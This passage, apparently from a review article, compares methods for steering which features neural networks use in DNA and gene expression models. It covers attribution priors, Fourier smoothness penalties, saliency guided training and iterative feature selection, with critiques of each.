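Experiments that change one base at a time reveal only the first three columns, where the last two rules give identical results. For both rules, these experiments would suggest a mask that leaves out both sites. That mask is wrong if either site is enough, in which case masks of A alone, B alone or both are all defensible. Under the first rule, each site accounts for 90% of the activity, so the measurements show that both matter but not how to divide relevance between them. Nagai and colleagues make the same point about saliency maps, which can't represent interactions because they score each base separately.

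Real enhancers differ widely in how much they depend on individual sites. One of Lalanne and colleagues' enhancers, near the gene *Lama1*, lost more than 75% of its activity when any one of eight sites was broken, while another, near *Gata4*, had no such site. Pairs of sites that simply back each other up don't explain the second enhancer's resilience, because breaking two sites together generally reduced activity no more than predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

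Across the five enhancers, exceptions to that multiplication rule were rare. This limits the problem for a network that predicts the logarithm of activity. Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, so one score per site may describe most pairs well. On the ordinary scale, the same sites seem to cooperate strongly. In parts of the enhancers, a long fragment was 7 to 15 times as active as its two halves added together. Multiplication alone can produce such a gap, since two halves that each raise activity eightfold would together raise it 64-fold, four times their sum.

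The rest of the sequence matters on either scale. Lalanne and colleagues put the same binding sites at the same positions in 400 different background sequences, which had little activity of their own. Activity varied 150-fold on average between backgrounds. How well a background worked with one set of sites barely predicted how well it worked with another, so any fixed score for the background bases would also be wrong.

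Measuring interactions directly takes far more data. A 300-base element has 900 possible single substitutions but 403,650 possible pairs of them. Lalanne and colleagues had too few copies to test pairs base by base, so they grouped changes by binding site. This grouping can show that two sites interact, but not which of their bases are responsible.

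## Training methods used where masks are missing

Gene expression data have no masks for individual patients, and only a few short stretches of DNA have detailed ones. To influence which features a network uses on such data, researchers need a substitute for the mask. The methods below are ordered roughly from most to least prior knowledge required, starting with a map of how genes interact and ending with only the labels.

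### Links between genes

Genes that work together in a cell will often matter to the same outcome. Erion and colleagues turned this expectation into an attribution prior that penalises a network when linked genes have different saliency:

L_exp = Σ_ij W_ij · (φ_i − φ_j)²

W_ij is the strength of the link between genes i and j, and φ_i is the average absolute saliency of gene i over all the training samples. Two genes with a link of strength 1 and saliencies of 4 and 2 add 4 to the sum each time the pair appears in it. If both saliencies are 3, they add nothing. The method requires knowing which genes belong together, but not how important each gene is.

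They computed saliency with their own variant of integrated gradients, because integrated gradients need a baseline input and there is no obvious neutral gene expression profile. Their variant, expected gradients, uses other training samples as baselines:

saliency of feature d = average of (x_d − x′_d) · ∂F/∂x_d, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here x′ is a random training sample and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Integrated gradients usually take 20 to 300 gradient computations per example. With expected gradients, one random draw per example at each training step is enough, because the errors average out over many steps.

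The task was to predict how well drugs kill cancer cells from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The input was a patient's gene expression profile plus a code for the drug, and the output was the concentration that kills half the cells. The links came from the public database HumanBase, in the version for the tissue closest to this leukaemia.

Erion and colleagues found that a two-layer network trained with the prior predicted drug response significantly better than every alternative they tried, including an ordinary network and a graph convolutional network, which builds the links into its structure. When they randomised the links, the prior gave no improvement over ordinary training. This control, which many studies of image masks lack, shows that the biological content of the links mattered. Applying the same penalty to plain input gradients did not significantly improve on ordinary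 training either. They argue that plain gradients miss features whose effect has saturated.

The genes with the highest saliency also belonged to more known pathways than those in an ordinary network. This is weaker evidence, because a penalty that spreads saliency over linked genes tends to favour whole pathways whether or not they affect drug response.

The prior does determine how to weight genes A and B, which always have equal values. If the two are linked, the penalty is lowest when their weights are equal. This is a compromise that doesn't identify which gene is relevant.

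The prior also can't mark a gene as relevant for one patient but not for another, as a mask could, because it averages saliency over all patients and all drugs. It can't mark genes as irrelevant either. If a batch effect shifts thousands of linked genes together, a network can recognise the hospital by spreading its saliency evenly over them, and the penalty will be low.

### Facts about each gene

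Biologists often know something about a gene without knowing how much it matters to a given prediction. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, let training work out how to use such facts. Their method has four steps:

1. The researchers describe every gene by a few facts, such as how often it mutates in the disease and whether it regulates other genes.
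2. A small second network takes the facts about one gene and predicts its importance.
3. The main network takes one training step, with a penalty on the difference between its saliency and the predicted importance.
4. The small network takes one step towards the main network's saliency, and training returns to step 3.

The explanation loss for one sample is Σ_d |s_d − g_d|, where g_d is the predicted importance of gene d and is the same for every patient.

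Weinberger and colleagues tested this on two small collections. In the first, networks predicted the level of a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease from 12,326 genes in 1,742 brain samples, with four facts per gene. In the second, they predicted the response of 217 leukaemia patients' cells to the drug dasatinib, with five facts per gene. The table gives the average squared error over five divisions of the data:

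| Training | Alzheimer's protein | Leukaemia drug |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Penalty on the size of the weights (L1) | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Facts added to the input | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Prior learned from random noise | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Prior learned from facts | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The prior learned from facts had the lowest error on both tasks, and the noise control suggests that the facts themselves helped. The gain is less certain because the standard errors were as large as most of the differences, at 0.12 or more on the first task and about 0.07 or more on the second. On the leukaemia data, the L1 penalty alone, which uses no biological knowledge, achieved about two thirds of the improvement.

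The loss as written also has a problem. Weinberger and colleagues used expected gradients, which can be positive or negative and average to zero for each gene over the training data, because swapping the sample and the baseline reverses the sign. A single target per gene would therefore usually settle near zero, and the penalty would mostly shrink all saliency. The code presumably compares absolute values, which would avoid this.

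The small network learns what counts as important only from the main network, so it can't correct the main network's existing preferences. In the leukaemia test, it mainly learned to favour hub genes, whose activity is connected with that of many other genes. That agrees with earlier research on cancer. But if the main network had relied on a batch effect that was strongest in hub genes, the small network would still have learned to favour those genes and would have reinforced the main network's mistake.

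### The expected shape of a saliency map

For DNA, even the length of a typical motif is useful knowledge. A network that recognises motifs should have high saliency over runs of at least six or seven bases and low saliency elsewhere. If saliency instead jumps up and down from one base to the next, the network is probably responding to noise. Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, penalise such rapid changes:

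1. A program computes a saliency value for each position from the input gradients and smooths the values slightly.
2. A Fourier transform expresses the resulting curve as a sum of waves. Wave i completes i cycles over the length of the sequence.
3. The program divides the height of each wave by the total height of all the waves, which gives shares m₁, m₂, and so on.
4. The explanation loss is the weighted share that is missing from the slow waves:

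L_exp = 1 − Σ_i w_i m_i

The weight w_i is 1 up to a limit T and 1/(1 + (i − T)^0.2) above it, so faster waves gradually count for less. In a sequence of 1,000 bases, a wave that repeats every seven bases completes about 143 cycles, which gives a rough idea of where to set T. The loss doesn't depend on the position or number of motifs.

Tseng and colleagues trained networks to predict the binding of several transcription factors, and how accessible the DNA is in a leukaemia cell line. Some networks predicted a yes/no answer and others the measurement at every base. The researchers used input gradients in training but tested with DeepSHAP, an attribution method that compares each sequence with shuffled versions of itself.

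| Measure | Ordinary training | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency on planted motifs (simulated DNA) | 21.8% | 65.9% |
| Saliency on binding sites found by a separate experiment | 68.9% | 78.7% |
| Saliency on footprints in accessible DNA | 23.6% | 29.8% |
| Accuracy, binding of SPI1 | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy, accessibility | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The planted motifs are the clearest test because their positions are exact masks that training never used. Maps from networks trained with the prior also varied less across random starting weights, which matters to biologists who want to read motifs from the maps.

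The gains in accuracy, between 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points across four datasets, don't depend on knowledge about motifs. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights improved prediction more, although it made the maps worse. In the reviews published with the paper (NeurIPS, 2020), one reviewer asked the researchers to state this disadvantage clearly. Another pointed out that the prior applies only to positive examples, so it needs data with a clear division between bound and unbound sequences. Reviewers also doubted that the prior would suit very short or variable motifs, such as those that proteins recognise in RNA.

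DNA poses another problem for any penalty on gradients. Nagai and colleagues note that gradients measure changes that can't occur in real sequences, which adds noise to the maps. For example, the four inputs at a position always add up to 1, so all four gradients could rise by the same amount without changing the network's prediction for any real sequence. The improvements in Tseng and colleagues' maps also appeared with DeepSHAP, so the prior must have changed more than this noise.

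Erion and colleagues had already proposed two simpler priors on the shape of a map. The smoothness prior penalises every difference in saliency between neighbouring positions, and the sparsity prior rewards a map in which a few features have most of the saliency. For p features, the sparsity loss is −2G, where G is the Gini coefficient:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |φ_i − φ_j| / (2p · Σ_i φ_i)

G is 0 when all features have equal saliency, and close to 1 when one of many features has all the saliency. Erion and colleagues trained networks to predict who would survive ten years, using medical records with 118 features from only 100 patients. Over 200 repetitions, the sparsity prior gave more accurate predictions than the other penalties they tried.

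The smoothness and sparsity priors suit DNA less well than the Fourier prior. The smoothness prior penalises even the step up in saliency at the edge of a real motif, and the sparsity loss is lowest when a single base has all the saliency. After Tseng and colleagues tuned both priors for SPI1, the models trained with them had prediction losses of 0.268 and 0.269, compared with 0.262 for the Fourier prior, and their saliency maps picked out the bound regions less well.

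On small colour photographs, Erion and colleagues' smoothness prior lowered accuracy from 93% to 85%, although the network then coped much better with added noise. They had allowed a loss of up to ten points when choosing λ, the weight given to the prior.

A prior on the shape of saliency maps can reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut if the shortcut produces a map that the prior penalises. Tseng and colleagues showed this with simulated DNA in which the background of positive sequences contained up to 4 percentage points more G and C than that of negative ones. A network that relies on this difference gives positive saliency to each G or C and negative saliency to each A or T. These letters are mixed together, so the map changes sign every few bases and the Fourier prior penalises it. Networks trained with the prior relied less on the background, but motifs rich in G and C kept their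 importance.

The prior would not have detected a shortcut that looks like a motif. If a laboratory procedure left the same ten-base fragment in every positive sequence, a network that relied on it would have a smooth map with one clear peak. Only a negative mask, or someone who recognised the fragment, could distinguish it from a binding site.

### Hiding the features with the smallest gradients

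Saliency guided training uses no biological knowledge. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, designed it to make saliency maps less noisy for any kind of data. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every input feature.
2. Hide the k features with the smallest gradients. In images and time series, random values replace them; in text, a neighbouring word with high saliency does.
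3. Run both the original input x and the altered input x̃ through the network.
4. Adjust the weights to lower L_pred(f(x), y) + λ · KL(f(x), f(x̃)).

The KL term is zero when the network gives the same class probabilities for both inputs. Training therefore favours networks whose output does not depend on the hidden features. Ismail and colleagues used λ = 1 throughout and chose k separately for each dataset.

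Their formula sorts gradients by value, so it would hide features with strongly negative gradients first. Those features can matter a lot, so the formula should sort by absolute value to achieve its stated purpose.

The method doubles the memory needed and slows training. On small colour photographs, one pass through the data took 75 seconds instead of 24, and training needed 124 passes instead of 118. Training therefore took about two and a half hours instead of 47 minutes.

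In film reviews, the words with the highest saliency became a better guide to what the network used. Removing them lowered the predicted probability by 0.24, compared with 0.20 after ordinary training, while keeping only those words lowered it by 0.013 instead of 0.042. The improvements were smaller for factual claims and sentence pairs. Ismail and colleagues also tested synthetic time series in which they knew which values carried the signal. The method helped convolutional networks find those values but often made transformers' maps slightly worse.

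These tests measure fidelity, which the method seems to improve in many networks, but they don't show that a network uses the right features. Ismail and colleagues present their method as an alternative to training with ground-truth explanations, but the skin cancer example shows why it can't replace a mask. The linear classifier in that example scores a lesion by its border, x₁, and by the coloured patch, x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂. If it relies mostly on the patch, w₁ is the smaller weight, so the method hides the border. Replacing x₁ with a random value r changes the score by w₁(r − x₁), and for small changes the KL term is roughly proportional to w₁².

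A negative mask over the patch would have added λw₂² to the loss. Saliency guided training instead penalizes w₁, the weight on the lesion, as a negative mask over the lesion would. This makes the saliency map cleaner and more faithful but also makes the classifier more dependent on the patch.

None of Ismail and colleagues' tests contained a shortcut that failed in the test data, so they neither confirm nor rule out this effect. The closest evidence is the mixed results of ALIGN, whose masks also depend on which features the classifier relies on. Hiding features at random moments can also regularise the model, and that benefit might outweigh the harm when the shortcut is weak.

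### A version for DNA

*AttnGen* (Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi, 2026) adapts saliency guided training to DNA. It estimates importance during the forward pass to avoid the extra gradient computation. The network converts each base into an embedding of 128 numbers. AttnGen averages these numbers at each position, ranks the positions by their averages and hides the lowest ones. It then uses the same KL term with λ = 0.1.

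They tested it on 100,000 sequences of 200 bases, which the network had to classify as human or worm:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No positions hidden | 95.83% |
| Lowest 10% hidden | 96.73% |
| Lowest 20% hidden | 96.10% |
| Lowest 50% hidden | 95.55% |
| Lowest 75% hidden | 79.81% |
| Random 10% hidden | 95.88% |
| Lowest 10% hidden, no KL term | 95.98% |

The importance scores that Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi use are unlikely to be informative. They compute each score from the embedding of a base, which depends only on its letter, so every A in a sequence has the same score, whether or not it is part of a motif. The ranking therefore only orders the four letters. Hiding the lowest-ranked positions did give better results than hiding random ones, which they take as evidence that the scores are informative.

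If the four letters are equally common, each fills about 50 of the 200 positions. Hiding 10% or 20% of the positions would then hide only copies of the lowest-ranked letter. Hiding 75% would leave little more than the positions of one letter, which may be why accuracy collapses. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi conclude that the importance estimates are specific to each sequence because the hidden positions differ between sequences. But each letter's positions also differ between sequences, so the hidden positions would differ even if the estimates depended only on the letter.

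The loss doesn't train the scores to reflect importance either, because the scores affect the loss only through the choice of positions to hide, and that choice has no useful gradient. The 0.9-point advantage over ordinary training was measured on one dataset with one random seed.

In a separate check, hiding the ten positions with the largest gradients lowered a trained network's accuracy by 14.5 points. This shows that gradients identify positions the network uses, but it doesn't test the embedding scores. Even true attention scores, which account for context, would need checking. *Transformer models in genomics*, a review, warns that attention weights don't establish causes and can follow spurious correlations. In the human and worm data, one such correlation could be the overall mix of bases, which a method that hides one letter at a time cannot distinguish from a biological signal.

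### Dropping the weakest features

Saliency guided training hides features temporarily. The feature-selection method that Cancela and colleagues developed removes them for good:

1. Train a classifier on all the remaining features, preferably several times.
2. Compute the saliency of every feature for every training example.
3. Add up the absolute values within each class, rescale them so that each class counts equally, and rank the features by the total.
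4. Drop the lowest-ranked features and start again, until few enough are left.

They wanted examples that the classifier gets right to count most. Ordinary input gradients do the opposite, since they almost vanish when a prediction is confident. Cancela and colleagues take the gradient of −log(1 − p) instead, where p is the probability of the right class. For a two-class model with weights w, this gives

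p(1 − p)w / (1 − p) = pw

which is nearly w for a confident right answer and nearly zero for a confident wrong one.

On Arcene, one type of support vector machine improved from 72% accuracy with all 10,000 features to 88% with 19 of them. Another type had already reached 87% with all the features, so the method mainly made the model much smaller. The 88% is also the best result across many feature-list lengths, which favours any method that ranks features.

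Repeating the procedure matters because it removes redundant features. A classifier given 39 of the 784 pixels in pictures of clothing reached 67.9% accuracy when a small network ranked the pixels once, and 82.6% when the network dropped the weakest pixels in stages. A larger network, also working in stages, led to only 78.0% accuracy, and Cancela and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted the training data. When they deliberately overfitted the ranking model in a separate test on Arcene, the selected features became much worse.

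This is a serious limitation for gene expression, where genes far outnumber patients and overfitting is hard to avoid. Cancela and colleagues also say that their method doesn't handle correlated features unless the classifier does. If genes A and B are interchangeable, which one ranks lower may depend on chance in the first round of training. If A ranks lower and the method drops it, the final classifier can't use it, even if A is the gene that affects the disease.

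The method computes saliency for each patient but adds the results into one ranking for all patients, so a gene that matters in a small group can easily rank too low to be kept. A shortcut present in most patients will rank highly, and dropping the lower-ranked features removes the alternatives that a network might have used instead.

### Training models that avoid each other's features

The methods that rely only on labels all strengthen the features a network already prefers. Ross and colleagues did the reverse in a procedure they call find-another-explanation. It creates negative masks from a network's own saliency:

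1. Train a network without masks.
2. For each training example, mark every feature whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one. This usually marks 2% to 5% of the features.
3. Train a new network with these marks as negative masks, using the same penalty as for masks drawn by people.
4. Add the new network's strongest features to the masks and repeat.
5. Stop when accuracy falls or the saliency maps no longer change, then show all the networks to an expert.

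The expert has to judge only a few networks instead of drawing a mask for each example. The number of accurate networks is also a rough estimate of how many ways there are to predict the label.

On the small images with two valid rules, the first network used the four corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy maps and low accuracy, as expected, because there was no third rule. On Iris-Cancer, which combines flower and tumour measurements, the first network relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later networks were less accurate on the training data but more accurate on test data without the flower measurements.

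On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition restored test accuracy to the level of unaltered digits, although the procedure used no information about the planted squares. This is the most direct evidence on whether strengthening a network's preferences can strengthen a shortcut. The features with the largest gradients included the squares, and penalising those features corrected the network. Saliency guided training would have kept the same features and hidden weaker ones, often parts of the digit.

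However, the procedure provides no way to tell when to stop. If the first network already relies on the right features, every later one has to avoid them. By the last repetition, some networks on Decoy MNIST had begun to use the squares again. Results also became erratic when λ was too large. In a test on messages from online discussion groups, each network relied on somewhat different words to tell atheist from Christian groups. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

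Someone therefore has to choose between the networks. Like choosing λ, this requires either validation data without the shortcut or an expert who recognises it. An expert can see that a grey square has nothing to do with a digit, but the choice is much harder for gene expression. Several separate groups of genes can predict the outcome of breast cancer about equally well, so the procedure could produce a long series of accurate networks, none of them obviously wrong.

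A network can also switch from gene A to gene B without learning anything different about the disease. Ross and colleagues suggest that experts look first at examples on which the networks disagree. For A and B, these would be cases where a drug or mutation has changed only one of the genes.
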